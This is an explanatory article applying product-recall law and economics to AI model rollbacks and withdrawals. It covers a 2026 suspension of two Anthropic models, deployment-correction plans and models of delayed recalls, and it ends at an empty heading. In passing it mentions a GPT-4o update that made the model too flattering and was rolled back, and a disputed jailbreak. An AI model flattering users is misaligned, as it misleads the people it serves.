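# When AI developers roll back or withdraw deployed models, and what recall research predicts

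## What counts as recalling an AI model

A product recall is any action that corrects a faulty product already in users' hands or stops its use, whether the maker chooses it or an authority orders it. Most recall law concerns physical goods such as cars, toys, food and medical devices. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do something similar when they reverse an update, switch off a feature, or withdraw a whole model after people have begun to use it.

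Recalling a car and withdrawing an AI model can look very different. In February 2018 Toyota learned of a wiring fault in its Prius cars. It decided on a recall on August 30, told the US road safety regulator and the owners in September, and left its dealers to repair nearly a million cars, according to filings compiled in *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024). The AI company Anthropic received a US government order about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). About three and a half hours later, the company's status page listed both models as suspended, according to the outage tracker IsDown's copy of the page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access only by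 foreign nationals, but that included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). The company saw no way to comply except to disable the models for everyone.

### Hosted models and open weights

Anthropic could move that fast because the models were hosted. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set by training, and a hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users reach the model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Ordinary users never hold a copy, so one change at the server reaches all of them. The June suspension took effect across Anthropic's chat site, its API and two of its tools for work, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

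More than one company may still have to act. Amazon's cloud service also offered the two models, and Amazon told customers in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Downstream developers are the companies and individuals who build products on someone else's model, and those products can change or break when the model changes or disappears.

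An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but cannot delete or correct copies that people have already downloaded.

### Patch, rollback, withdrawal, retirement

The mildest thing a developer can do about a fault is to patch the model: to change the model itself, its standing instructions or the filters around it, and leave it in service. A rollback puts back the version that users had before. OpenAI did this in 2025 with an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering and agreeable, an episode it cites in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit. A withdrawal ends access to a model or a feature, for a time or for good, because of a fault or a risk. (EU product law keeps that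 word for stopping goods in the supply chain before they reach users.)

All three are recalls when a company does them because of a fault, since "recall" refers to the purpose of the action rather than the method. A patch that fixes a safety flaw is therefore a recall in this wide sense, even if no one outside the company notices, while a patch that only adds support for a new language is an ordinary improvement.

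Retirement is the planned end of an older model's service, usually with notice and a suggested replacement. Outsiders can easily confuse it with a withdrawal because users may lose the same things, and a developer embarrassed by a model could retire it early without calling it faulty. Anyone counting AI recalls therefore has to look at the stated reason and how much notice users got.

A decision not to release a model is not a recall either. In 2026, Anthropic held its Mythos system back from general release because the system was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. By contrast, it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, and suspended it within days. Holding a model back costs the developer sales, but there are no users to notify and no downstream products to break. The developer also decides from its own tests, since the public has not yet tried the model. If even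 a few customers have access through a limited release and then lose it because of a risk, that is a small withdrawal.

### The quarrel over the word

Carmakers faced this problem before AI developers did. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Teslas that had crashed into parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software. The investigation covered 765,000 vehicles and a dozen crashes, which injured 17 people and killed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In late September Tesla sent cars an update over the internet that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall notice.

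On October 12 NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The notice is due within five working days of when the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the defect. NHTSA asked whether Tesla intended to file one for the September update and, if not, on what technical or legal basis. Fortune (2021) reported the letter as a ruling that the update should have triggered a recall, which slightly overstates it. NHTSA also asked for a chronology of everything that had led to the update, and for Tesla's view of whether each of the crashes would have gone differently with the new software installed.

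Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2014 that "the word 'recall' needs to be recalled", and in 2023 he called it "anachronistic and just flat wrong". He has a point about the literal meaning, since the cars are not returned. But for NHTSA, a recall requires a notice, a deadline and a file that the public can read. A company that repairs a defect without announcing it may fix every car and still leave no record that the defect existed.

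Astvansh and colleagues tried to settle what "recall" means by reading 510 reports and papers, interviewing 25 practitioners and examining ten sets of recall data. They found little agreement. Several business definitions require customers to return the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a "removal or correction" as a recall, so a repair on the spot qualifies. Britain's food regulator uses "withdrawal" when shops must stop selling a food and "recall" when customers must return or destroy it. After the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called for a recall, while Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the aviation regulator issued a "directive".

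The term "voluntary" is also loose, because regulators influence some recalls without ordering them. NHTSA classed 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and late 2021 as ones it had influenced. For the FDA, the share of recalls "mandated" or "influenced" was 0.34% between 2002 and 2020. Astvansh and colleagues conclude that regulators with the power to order recalls seldom use it and prefer to persuade.

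Their definition covers an organization's actions, mandated or voluntary, that aim to prevent the use of consumer goods that have a safety defect or breach regulations. A software update can count as a recall, but a hosted model falls outside the definition for two reasons. First, recall law applies to goods, and a staff member of the US consumer product regulator told them that "by its very nature, a service cannot be recalled." Second, recall law covers things that individuals use, whether lay people or professionals, but not components that organizations buy to build into something else, and much API access fits the latter description. These limits reflect the scope of product safety statutes and are no reason to think that switching off a faulty model serves a different purpose from recalling a faulty heater.

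Anthropic used the word in its June 2026 statement, which disputed that a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, was cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." It did so even though, on the usual legal reading, a service cannot be recalled, whereas the carmaker's chief rejected the word for an action that the regulator treats as a recall. Each choice suited the speaker's argument. A representative of Canada's food inspection agency told Astvansh and colleagues that "recall" is the least popular word in the trade, and that avoiding it could play down the danger to consumers.

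A functional definition avoids most of these problems. It defines recalling an AI system as any action that stops people from using a faulty system, temporarily or permanently, and so prevents the harm it might do. Nothing has to be returned to the maker, and it doesn't matter whether the law classifies the system as a good or a service. But the definition doesn't provide a way to decide whether a system was faulty, which was the point in dispute in the Fable case.

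### The steps of a recall, and which ones leave a date

Every recall follows roughly the same steps. A defect enters the product. Someone notices a first signal, such as a complaint, an accident or an odd test result. The maker recognizes that the signal points to a real defect, decides to act, and carries out the decision. The action then reaches some share of the copies. For physical goods, this share is the completion rate, meaning the proportion of recalled units that someone repairs, returns or disables.

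| Step | Toyota Prius wiring, 2018 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cars of model years 2016 to 2018 | Disputed; Fable 5 went on general release in June |
| First signal | February 2018 | No public date |
| Recognition | During an internal investigation, February to August | Anthropic rejected the government's concern |
| Decision | August 30, 2018 | Government order, received June 12 at 5:21 p.m. |
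| Execution | Notices in September 2018, then repairs at dealers | Suspension notice about three and a half hours later |
| Share reached | Quarterly reports for at least six quarters | All users, cut off at the servers |

The Toyota column is nearly complete because US law requires carmakers to file these facts. For a hosted model, usually only the release and suspension dates are reliably public. The company knows from its own logs and messages when the first complaint came in and when engineers accepted that it was serious, but outsiders learn this only if the company publishes an account or a court or regulator compels one. In the Fable case, even Anthropic lacked part of the sequence because, by its account, the government's letter gave no specifics and the only evidence it received was verbal.

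Recognition is the hardest step to assign a date to. NHTSA's five-day period starts when a company knew or should have known of the defect, and that date is open to argument, which explains the request for a chronology from Tesla. Toyota took about six months from the first signal to reach a decision, then only days or weeks to tell the regulator. Studies of "time to recall" can therefore give very different figures for the same recall, depending on when they start counting.

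### An early plan for pulling models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, September 2023) describes what a developer would need in place before it could roll back or withdraw a model quickly. The paper, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts incident-response routines from computer security to the most capable hosted models. It excludes open models because the restrictions it discusses are largely unenforceable once others hold the weights.

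The process has four stages. During preparation, the developer identifies what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger action, decides who has authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot tolerate an interruption. During monitoring and analysis, it watches how people use the model, tests it again after release, and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it alerts the authorities, judges how severe the incident is, contains it, and fixes the cause. Recovery and follow-up include the tests the model must pass before it returns, notices and refunds to customers, and a review of why nobody caught the problem earlier.

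The responses run from narrow to total:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones;
- capping how many requests users can send;
- removing or filtering capabilities, for instance web browsing or output that looks like malware;
- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, or destroying it.

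A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's examples, evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting. The developer then rolls most users back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem, but keeps the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers. In another example, the night team shuts a model down at five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep, because the plan already gives the team that authority.

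O'Brien and colleagues also listed reasons a developer might hesitate to withdraw a model. Withdrawal can break customers' products and damage the developer's reputation. Revenue stops during the outage, and some customers will switch permanently to a competitor. Contracts may not allow a sudden interruption. Rivals may keep selling models with a similar flaw, so the cautious company loses business while the risk remains, and open models may soon match the capabilities it withdrew.

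The authors worried that developers would become less willing to withdraw models as other software came to depend on them. That worry is based on reasoning about incentives, with few cases to support it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days, both well before other companies depended on them. The Fable suspension was larger, but it is also a poor test because the model had been public for only days and Anthropic was obeying a legal order.

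The best evidence of what developers have adopted since is a survey that the Future of Life Institute ran for its July 2026 index. The institute asked companies which emergency measures they had in place. The options included a tested ability to roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours, a similar ability to restrict particular functions, a full live drill in the past year, a written plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock roster, and 24-hour contacts in government. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had every measure listed. OpenAI selected none of the standard options and instead wrote that it can roll models back globally and restrict their functions, and that it has formal plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. It did not commit to the 12-hour limit or mention a full drill. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. The index shows no answer to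 this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, and the other four companies it grades did not return the survey.

These are companies' descriptions of themselves, and a ticked box is weak evidence that a procedure works. Z.ai, which ticked the most boxes, received a D- overall. OpenAI's claim is better supported because the company had used its rollback procedure on GPT-4o the year before. The survey question also covered only the capacity to act, not what evidence would lead a company to use it.

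## Economic models of when a company recalls a product

Even a company that can pull a product quickly has to decide whether to do it, and economists model this decision as a choice under uncertainty. The company has some evidence of a defect, earns money for as long as it keeps selling, and faces costs that depend on whether and when it recalls. The models differ on whether the most important cost is lawsuits over past harm, lost future sales, or the penalty when outsiders find the fault first. Economists developed these models with drugs, cars and food in mind, so several assumptions need restating before they fit a hosted AI model.

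### Lawsuits and the floodgates effect

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Over the next few years, studies tentatively linked it to heart trouble, and Merck updated the warning label but kept selling the drug. After a further study substantiated the risk in September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx and thousands of people sued. The change was starker for Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol. Its label already carried a warning, but nobody had sued before Bayer recalled it in August 2001. Within a year, Bayer faced close to 15,000 lawsuits.

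In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar (2005) shows that heavier liability can make companies recall products later. Victims, their lawyers and juries treat a recall as an admission of fault, so it prompts claims over past harm that nobody would otherwise have filed. Ben-Shahar calls this the floodgates effect.

In his model, a company launches a product that everyone believes is safe. Later it privately receives a sign that the product may be harmful, and it must either recall the product or go on selling. The choice depends on five quantities:

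- V, the value of continued sales, which is both what the company earns and what the product is worth to its buyers;
- q, the chance that the product is harmful;
- H, the harm to a user if it is;
- α, past sales relative to the sales still to come;
- π, the chance that the company has to pay for a user's harm if it does not recall.

The symbol π also has another meaning. Some Vioxx patients who had heart attacks would have had them anyway, and π stands for the share of the harm that the product really caused. On that reading, the expected harm from further sales is qπH, and society gains from a recall if

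V < qπH.

Suppose that courts and consumers know everything the company knows, and that the company pays for exactly the harm it causes. If it keeps selling, it earns V and expects to pay for harm to both past and future users, which leaves it with V − qπ(1+α)H. If it recalls, it expects to pay only for harm to past users, qπαH. Because it owes that amount either way, it recalls when V < qπH. This is also when a recall is best for society, because the revenue from continued sales equals the benefit to buyers.

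The result changes when the company's evidence is private. If it stays quiet, only a share π of injured users, past and future, make it pay. If it recalls, every past user who suffered this kind of harm sues and wins, including those whose harm had another cause. The company now recalls only if

V − qπ(1+α)H < −qαH,

where the left side is its payoff from selling on and the right side its payoff from a recall. Rearranging gives

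V < q[π(1+α) − α]H.

The bracketed term equals π minus α(1−π), which represents the extra claims over past sales that a recall triggers. For q = 0.5, H = 10 and π = 0.6, the thresholds are as follows.

| Past sales relative to future sales (α) | Society gains from a recall if V is below | The company recalls if V is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

If V = 2 and α = 1, the company gets 2 − 6 = −4 by continuing to sell and −5 by recalling, so it keeps selling a product whose expected harm of 3 exceeds its benefit of 2. At α = 1.5, it will not voluntarily recall any product that still earns money. Since α grows with time on the market, a company that has sold a product for years has less incentive to recall it than one that has just launched. The California Supreme Court once reasoned that a longer time on the market raises a maker's exposure and therefore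 its incentive to act, which would be true if the recall itself did not add to the claims.

The size of the problem depends on which of the two meanings of π applies. If π is 0.6 because some victims fail to notice what hurt them, rather than because their harm had other causes, then the product caused all of the harm. Society's threshold in the example then rises to qH, or 5, while the company's stays the same.

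The same fear weakens the company's reason to investigate. Suppose that V = 4, so that on present evidence society would keep the product, and that a study costing k would settle whether it is harmful. If the study found harm, pulling the product would save society πH − V = 2. The study is therefore worth running if k < q(πH − V), which is 1. The company gains less from the same finding, since acting on it would open the floodgates. It pays for the study only if

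k < q([π(1+α) − α]H − V).

At α = 0.25 the right side is 0.5, so the company would not run a study costing 0.8, even though the study would benefit society. At α = 0.5 the right side is zero, because the company would not recall the product even with certain proof of harm. The company's incentive to run a study matches society's only when it would otherwise recall without further evidence. The chance that a study clears the product is then worth (1−q)V to both. This result contradicts some courts' assumption that liability for defects discovered after sale encourages safety research.

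Ben-Shahar assumes that a recall sets off a surge in lawsuits rather than deriving it, and two drugs are weak evidence for how general that surge is. His model also requires that a company face fewer successful claims if it does not recall. He keeps the share of successful claims at π for such a company, even though the public eventually learns whether the product is harmful. If a newspaper or regulator would have set off the lawsuits anyway, the company's liability for past sales is the same whether or not it recalls, and it gains nothing by delaying.

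### Remedies, and models that disagree

If recalling is too expensive, Ben-Shahar argues that raising liability would make matters worse. The remedy is to make recalls cheaper, which a court could do by cutting damages after a recall to a fraction π of the harm. In the example with α = 1, a recall would then cost the company 3 instead of 5, and it would recall whenever V was below 3. The court would have to know π, but it could estimate it roughly from the rise in lawsuits after a recall.

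Alternatively, a court could multiply damages by 1/π when a company did not recall. The court would still have to know π and which companies had held private evidence. Total damages would exceed the harm done, which might discourage companies from launching good products. If π is the share of harm that the product caused, the multiplier is also too large. The company in the example would recall whenever V was below 5, although a recall benefits society only when V is below 3.

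A more practical remedy already exists in Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have adopted. It stops plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury as proof that the product was defective. If the rule held the share of successful claims at π, companies would recall at the right point without courts having to estimate anything. But victims can still learn from a recall what may have hurt them. If a recall raised the share from 0.6 to 0.7 despite the rule, the company's threshold at α = 1 would be 2.5, which is much better than 1 but still below 3.

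Ben-Shahar also considers preemption, the doctrine that a federal agency's approval protects a maker from state lawsuits. He would apply it only to federally approved products, and only to units sold before the warning sign arrived, so courts would have to determine when it arrived. The US Supreme Court has since ruled on the wider doctrine, accepting it for medical devices in 2008 and rejecting it for drugs in 2009, according to a later revision of *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018).

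Courts could instead award punitive damages for deliberate delay, but they would have to establish what the company knew, when it knew it and how serious the risk then appeared. If courts made mistakes, companies could rush into recalls or conclude that they would be punished for any recall, however early.

American common law generally imposes no duty to recall a product, so a company cannot earn protection by fulfilling one. According to the law blogger Bexis (2024), Kentucky's highest court held in 2003 that recalls "are properly the province of administrative agencies", and the Kansas Supreme Court took the same view.

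Companies may recall too little even without a floodgates effect. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier 2011) models a maker that is liable for all injuries and can offer to buy a dangerous product back. Because the maker is the only buyer, it offers too low a price, and too many people keep using the product. It also starts too few buybacks, because it ignores the gain to owners who would gladly sell. Spier proposes holding the maker liable only if it failed to give a warning whose benefits justified its cost. Courts would have to know the risk, the product's value to its users and the cost of reaching them, and she calls these "heroic assumptions".

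*Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) finds that ending a company's liability once it has recalled a product may or may not lead to more recalls. Owners who can no longer sue have more reason to return the product, and each return costs the company money, which can discourage it from recalling. This concern matters little for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off every user at no extra cost per user.

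Henry and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that liability makes companies withdraw good products too early. In their model, evidence keeps arriving after launch, and the company withdraws the product once its confidence in it falls far enough. Under full liability, the company withdraws at the right time if it collects all the benefit of a good product. If others share the benefit, as they do with a vaccine, the company bears all the harm but gets only part of the benefit, so it withdraws too soon. Henry and colleagues cite evidence that lawsuits drove the drug Bendectin off the market in 1983, along with several vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s. Ben-Shahar concedes that in his own model, too, a company might recall too often if its price is less than what buyers gain. Which error dominates depends on how the floodgates effect compares with the benefits the company cannot charge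 for, and neither paper measures that.

### Lost sales and the life of a product

*Before It's Too Late* (Mao, Dong and Lee, 2022) focuses mainly on how a recall affects future sales. Sales in the model follow a Bass diffusion curve, a standard marketing model. Some people buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers did, so sales start slowly, climb as the product spreads and fall once most likely buyers have one. A recall early in the curve can disrupt this growth, but it does less damage near the end, when few sales remain.

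When the company notices a defect, it chooses how much effort to put into the investigation, and more effort makes the investigation shorter. Once it has identified a serious defect, it chooses the recall date. Waiting lets it sell the product for longer, but each unit sold in the meantime adds to the cost of repairs and compensation, and the regulator's penalty grows with the delay. The company picks the date at which one more day of waiting would cost as much as it brings in.

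According to *Before It's Too Late*, a company has more reason to delay a recall when it notices the defect early in the product's life, when media coverage of the recall would hurt sales badly, or when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of recalling a unit. If the margin is low enough, the company recalls at once. If the margin is very high, it delays no matter when it finds the defect. In between, it delays only if it finds the defect early.

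Companies that intend to delay a recall also investigate less. The penalty in the model is counted from the day the company identifies the defect, so investigating faster starts the penalty period sooner. Such a company's only reason to hurry is the chance that the defect is minor, and if it is certain that the defect is serious, it makes no effort to investigate. Ben-Shahar reached a similar conclusion when considering lawsuits, but in this model the cause is the design of the fine. A company may even prolong its investigation to shorten the official delay, so Mao and colleagues suggest penalising that as well.

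A 2021 abstract of *Before It's Too Late* states that noticing a defect earlier need not lead to an earlier recall. Engineers may know so little about a new product that diagnosing the defect takes longer and cancels the head start. A company that notices early also has the most sales left to protect, which gives it a reason to delay. Better early-warning data could therefore fail to help a regulator speed up recalls unless the penalty for delay is also large enough.

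*Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle* (Dong, Lee and Mao, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, tested the theory on cars and found that only recalls made early in a car model's life significantly affected its later sales. The data consisted of 15,361 monthly observations of US sales from January 2012 to August 2015, covering 27 manufacturers, 49 brands and 529 car models, according to *A Summary to the Paper "Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle"* (Lin, 2023). The test used difference-in-differences, which compared the change in a model's sales after a recall with the change in other models' sales over the same months. It controlled for the model's age within its cycle, its market share, and its record of complaints, crashes and casualties. The 2022 version reports evidence from the car industry that supports its predictions.

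The sales result shows that early recalls are followed by lower sales, which gives companies a motive to wait, but it doesn't show that they act on that motive. Companies also choose when to recall, so if they recall products with frightening defects sooner than those with less alarming ones, early recalls would be followed by lower sales even if timing made no difference.

Lin offers a case from outside the car industry. The maker of Apple Sidra, a popular Taiwanese soft drink, received 122 complaints in July 2018 but did not recall the drink until November. It sold 2.35 million bottles between July and September and paid fines of 2.2 million New Taiwan dollars, or less than one New Taiwan dollar per bottle.

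### How much evidence is enough

*Optimal Decision Rules for Product Recalls* (Sezer and Haksöz, 2012) models how suspicion builds up from one complaint to the next, which neither of these models covers in much detail. It treats a recall as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the seller must decide when to stop watching and act. The seller has sold a batch that may contain a fault, and can recall it at any time by refunding the price. If a customer exposes the fault first, the seller pays a much larger penalty on every item sold. Faulty items wear out sooner, so each early failure raises the likelihood ratio, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, and periods without failures lower it. The seller should recall as soon as the ratio crosses a threshold, which shifts as items wear out.

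In the model's numerical example, the seller has sold 15 items at a price of 4, the penalty is 100 per item, and the initial chance of a fault is 1%. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8. In a simulated faulty batch, the seller should recall at the 11th failure, even though the chance that no customer has found the fault by then is only about 30%. A company can therefore act late and still have acted reasonably on what it knew. The model leaves out false alarms by customers and assumes that all the items sell at once, so the numbers illustrate the rule but can't be used to estimate real delays.

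A larger penalty for being caught makes this seller recall sooner, because a recall ends its exposure. In Ben-Shahar's model, however, the recall itself creates much of the exposure. Whether liability speeds or slows recalls therefore depends on whether the recall or the discovery triggers the payment.

Companies can also hide a suspected defect. General Motors knew of a faulty ignition switch as early as 2004 and recalled 2.6 million cars over it in 2014, according to *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020). The paper's model compares the United States, where the regulator announces its investigations, with Britain, where the regulator announces nothing until it has confirmed a defect. Under either policy, a carmaker has reason to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Only the American policy also gives it reason to hide a defect that could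 be serious but may well not exist, because the announcement alone would reduce its sales. The paper suggests keeping investigations confidential when a suspected defect could do significant harm.

### Restating the assumptions for hosted models

In Ben-Shahar's model, a recall costs nothing to carry out because the company just stops selling. This assumption is a poor fit for car recalls but suits an AI model that can be switched off at the server. Lower recall costs lead to earlier recalls in some economic models but not in others. In Sezer and Haksöz's model, a cheaper recall justifies acting on weaker evidence. In Mao and colleagues' model, a carmaker has a reason to hurry because the number of units to repair keeps growing. An AI developer with nothing to repair lacks that reason. Unless it owes users substantial compensation, its margin is also enormous relative to its recall cost,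 and under that condition the company in the model always delays.

The cost of retrieval is also not always close to zero. AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software, may store memories and change outside systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that rolling back an agent may require restoring a snapshot of its memory and matching older versions of tools and APIs. Some side effects on outside systems cannot be reversed.

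A developer loses less revenue if it can restore an earlier version. Withdrawing the model costs it all of V, whereas rolling back costs only what the new version adds to the old one. In the example with α = 1, the company would not withdraw a product worth 2. If the previous version is safe and keeps 1.5 of that value, the cost falls to 0.5, and the company rolls back. At α = 1.5, it would not roll back even at this lower cost.

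Users may also lose more from a withdrawal than the company loses in revenue. Many people use AI models for free or would pay more than they do, and Henry and colleagues expect withdrawals to come too early in that situation. Unlike Spier's car and grill owners, users of a hosted model cannot decide for themselves whether to keep using a risky product, so a shutdown also takes the model from those who would sensibly accept the risk.

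The floodgates effect depends on α, the ratio of past to future use, so a large pool of past users does not by itself make the effect worse for AI. If use is steady, an update that a developer reverses after three days, and that would otherwise have served for six months, has an α below 0.02. A model with a year of use behind it and a month left before retirement has an α of 12. Both might have hundreds of millions of users. The fear of claims over past use should therefore have little effect on a quick rollback and a large effect on the withdrawal of an old model.

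Harm from a model is often hard to trace, which lowers π. Someone who made a bad medical decision after talking to a chatbot may never connect the two, or might have made the same decision without it. If π is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the company in Ben-Shahar's model will not recall a profitable product once past use exceeds about 43% of future use. Chat logs can raise π because they can show a court exactly what the model told the user.

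It is less clear that AI developers mainly fear lawsuits. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of documented failures of language-model applications, found that damage to reputation was the main harm to the companies deploying them. Legal liability was the main harm in just over 10% of incidents. Failures that attract attention are more likely to be documented, so the review probably overstates reputational damage, but it gives some reason to take lost sales at least as seriously as the floodgates effect. The evidence on ordinary products is also mixed, and some studies reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) find that greater liability has little or no effect on product safety.

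Finally, a developer can undo a withdrawal. In Sezer and Haksöz's model a recall is final, so a false alarm costs the seller the whole refund. A developer can take a model down for two days, test it and put it back, so it loses less from a false alarm and should need less evidence before acting. Reversibility also helps regulators. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision, in a setting where undoing the activity is costly. The case for such a promise is weaker when reversal takes minutes. However, the developer cannot undo the announcement, and if the public takes a two-day pause as an admission of fault, lawsuits can go ahead after the model returns.

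### Predictions

The economic models yield four predictions that can begin to be tested against the record of withdrawn and rolled-back AI models. Each economic model includes only one company, so none can explain why carmakers' recalls tend to cluster.

**Developers will roll back faster than they withdraw.** Having a safe earlier version reduces the revenue at stake, which favours action in most of the economic models. The prediction is wrong if developers withdraw AI models that have no replacement as readily as they roll back others with similarly severe faults.

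**A model's age will affect how quickly developers withdraw it, but the theories predict opposite effects.** If past claims drive the decision, the time from first signal to withdrawal should lengthen as a model ages. If lost sales drive it, developers should take longest to withdraw new models, whose growth is still ahead, and less time to withdraw models near retirement. Faults that injure people are most likely to follow the first pattern, and merely embarrassing faults the second. A test has to separate the two kinds of fault because their effects could otherwise cancel out.

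**Developers will avoid admitting fault where past users could sue.** The floodgates effect arises because people read a recall as an admission of fault, so a developer can reduce it by patching the model quietly or retiring it on a schedule. If so, public explanations will be fuller for faults that harmed nobody than for faults linked to injuries. Outsiders can test this by comparing published explanations, but they will miss patches that were never announced.

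**Publicity will speed up withdrawals once outsiders can demonstrate the fault, but publicity about suspicions may lead developers to hide them.** When users can reproduce a fault themselves, the developer gains little by staying silent and is close to incurring the penalty for being caught that Sezer and Haksöz describe. In a study of car recalls in China and the United States, Geng likewise finds in theory that the effect of market pressure depends on how likely people are to detect defects, while stronger regulation always makes recalls more likely. Cho and colleagues' result suggests that publicity could instead discourage developers from reporting suspected faults that only they can see. A rule that made every early report public could therefore speed up withdrawals of visibly faulty models but reduce reports about the rest.

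## Statistical studies of recalls of cars, toys, drugs and devices

Economic models mostly treat a recall as a calculation one company makes on its own. Researchers can use recall records to check how long companies take to recall a product, what slows them down and whether they watch one another. Nearly all of this evidence is American, and much of it concerns cars.

### Carmakers that recall together

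In *Hiding in the Herd* (2021), Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues analysed 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% of them fell into clusters, in which one leading recall sets off others soon afterwards. The average cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the leading one. In a later example, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves on August 21, 2017, and within days Honda recalled cars over a fuel tank and Chrysler over an oil hose, according to *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021).

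The researchers identified the clusters with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Its best-developed uses are in seismology and finance, according to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024). In a common version, the rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ a·e^(−b(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier events. The background rate is μ. Each event adds a jump of size a, which then fades at speed b. Suppose that μ is 0.1 recalls a day, a is 0.2 and b is 0.25. A single recall triples the rate to 0.3, and ten days later the rate is almost back to 0.1. Each recall directly triggers a/b = 0.8 others on average, each of those triggers 0.8 more, and the chain adds up to four followers. If a were zero, recalls would arrive independently of one another.

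The model's estimates of influence are based only on dates, so anything else that bunches recalls together can look like imitation. Some bunching is chance. Over the 48 years there was one recall every 5.6 days, so an average 34-day stretch would contain about six, compared with 8.6 in the average cluster, including its leader. The study found 266 clusters, according to ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021). They covered about half the calendar and 73% of the recalls, so the bunching is real but milder than the 73% figure alone suggests. In a Hawkes model with a constant background rate, a busy decade will also look like contagion.

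Carmakers also buy parts from the same suppliers, so one bad component can produce several recalls at once. A rival's recall may prompt engineers to check their own cars, or prompt the regulator to ask about them. Recalls could therefore cluster even if no company were trying to hide among the others. ExpertFile reports that carmakers often followed a competitor's recall even when the defects were unrelated, which counts against the supplier explanation. 31% of Toyota's recalls started a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% of other companies' recalls. The researchers think companies prefer to hide behind a leader with an excellent reputation. But a fault at Toyota is also a good reason for a less careful carmaker to check its own cars more closely.

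Stock-market penalties give companies a motive to wait for a competitor to recall first. An event study compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return expected from the wider market's movement. On this measure, the penalty for a leading recall was up to 67% larger than for a following one. If following cost a company 0.3% of its market value, leading would cost up to 0.5%. The penalty for a following recall grew with the time since the leading recall, and the penalty for a leading recall grew with the length of the period without recalls before it.

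Part of that discount may come from how it is measured. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) examined 816 recalls across several industries and found that rivals' shares also tended to fall when a company announced a recall. If Honda's shares fall on the day of Ford's recall, some of the loss from Honda's own later recall has already happened, and an event study of that recall will miss it. The effect on rivals was statistically weak, so this probably explains only some of the gap.

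Neither the clusters nor the share prices show that any carmaker delayed recalling cars it knew were defective. Ball said that companies delay "consciously or unconsciously". To tell which, researchers would need to know when each company learned of its defect. The FDA requires makers of drugs and devices to give the date they became aware of a defect, but Roddel reports that NHTSA has no such requirement for cars. Carmakers do describe the history of a defect in their recall filings, and researchers have since extracted awareness dates from them. If followers turned out to have known about their defects for much longer than leaders had, the case that they hid them would be far stronger.

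The pattern may also have changed since 2013. NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls of cars and equipment in 2024, nearly three a day, according to its *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*. At that rate, a company that wants other recalls to draw attention away from its own can find one on almost any day. A newer paper, *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025), treats a company's place in the sequence, how far its recall comes after a competitor's recall of a substitute product, and its delay in telling owners that a fix is ready as separate factors that could affect sales and share prices.

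### Severe defects and slow recalls

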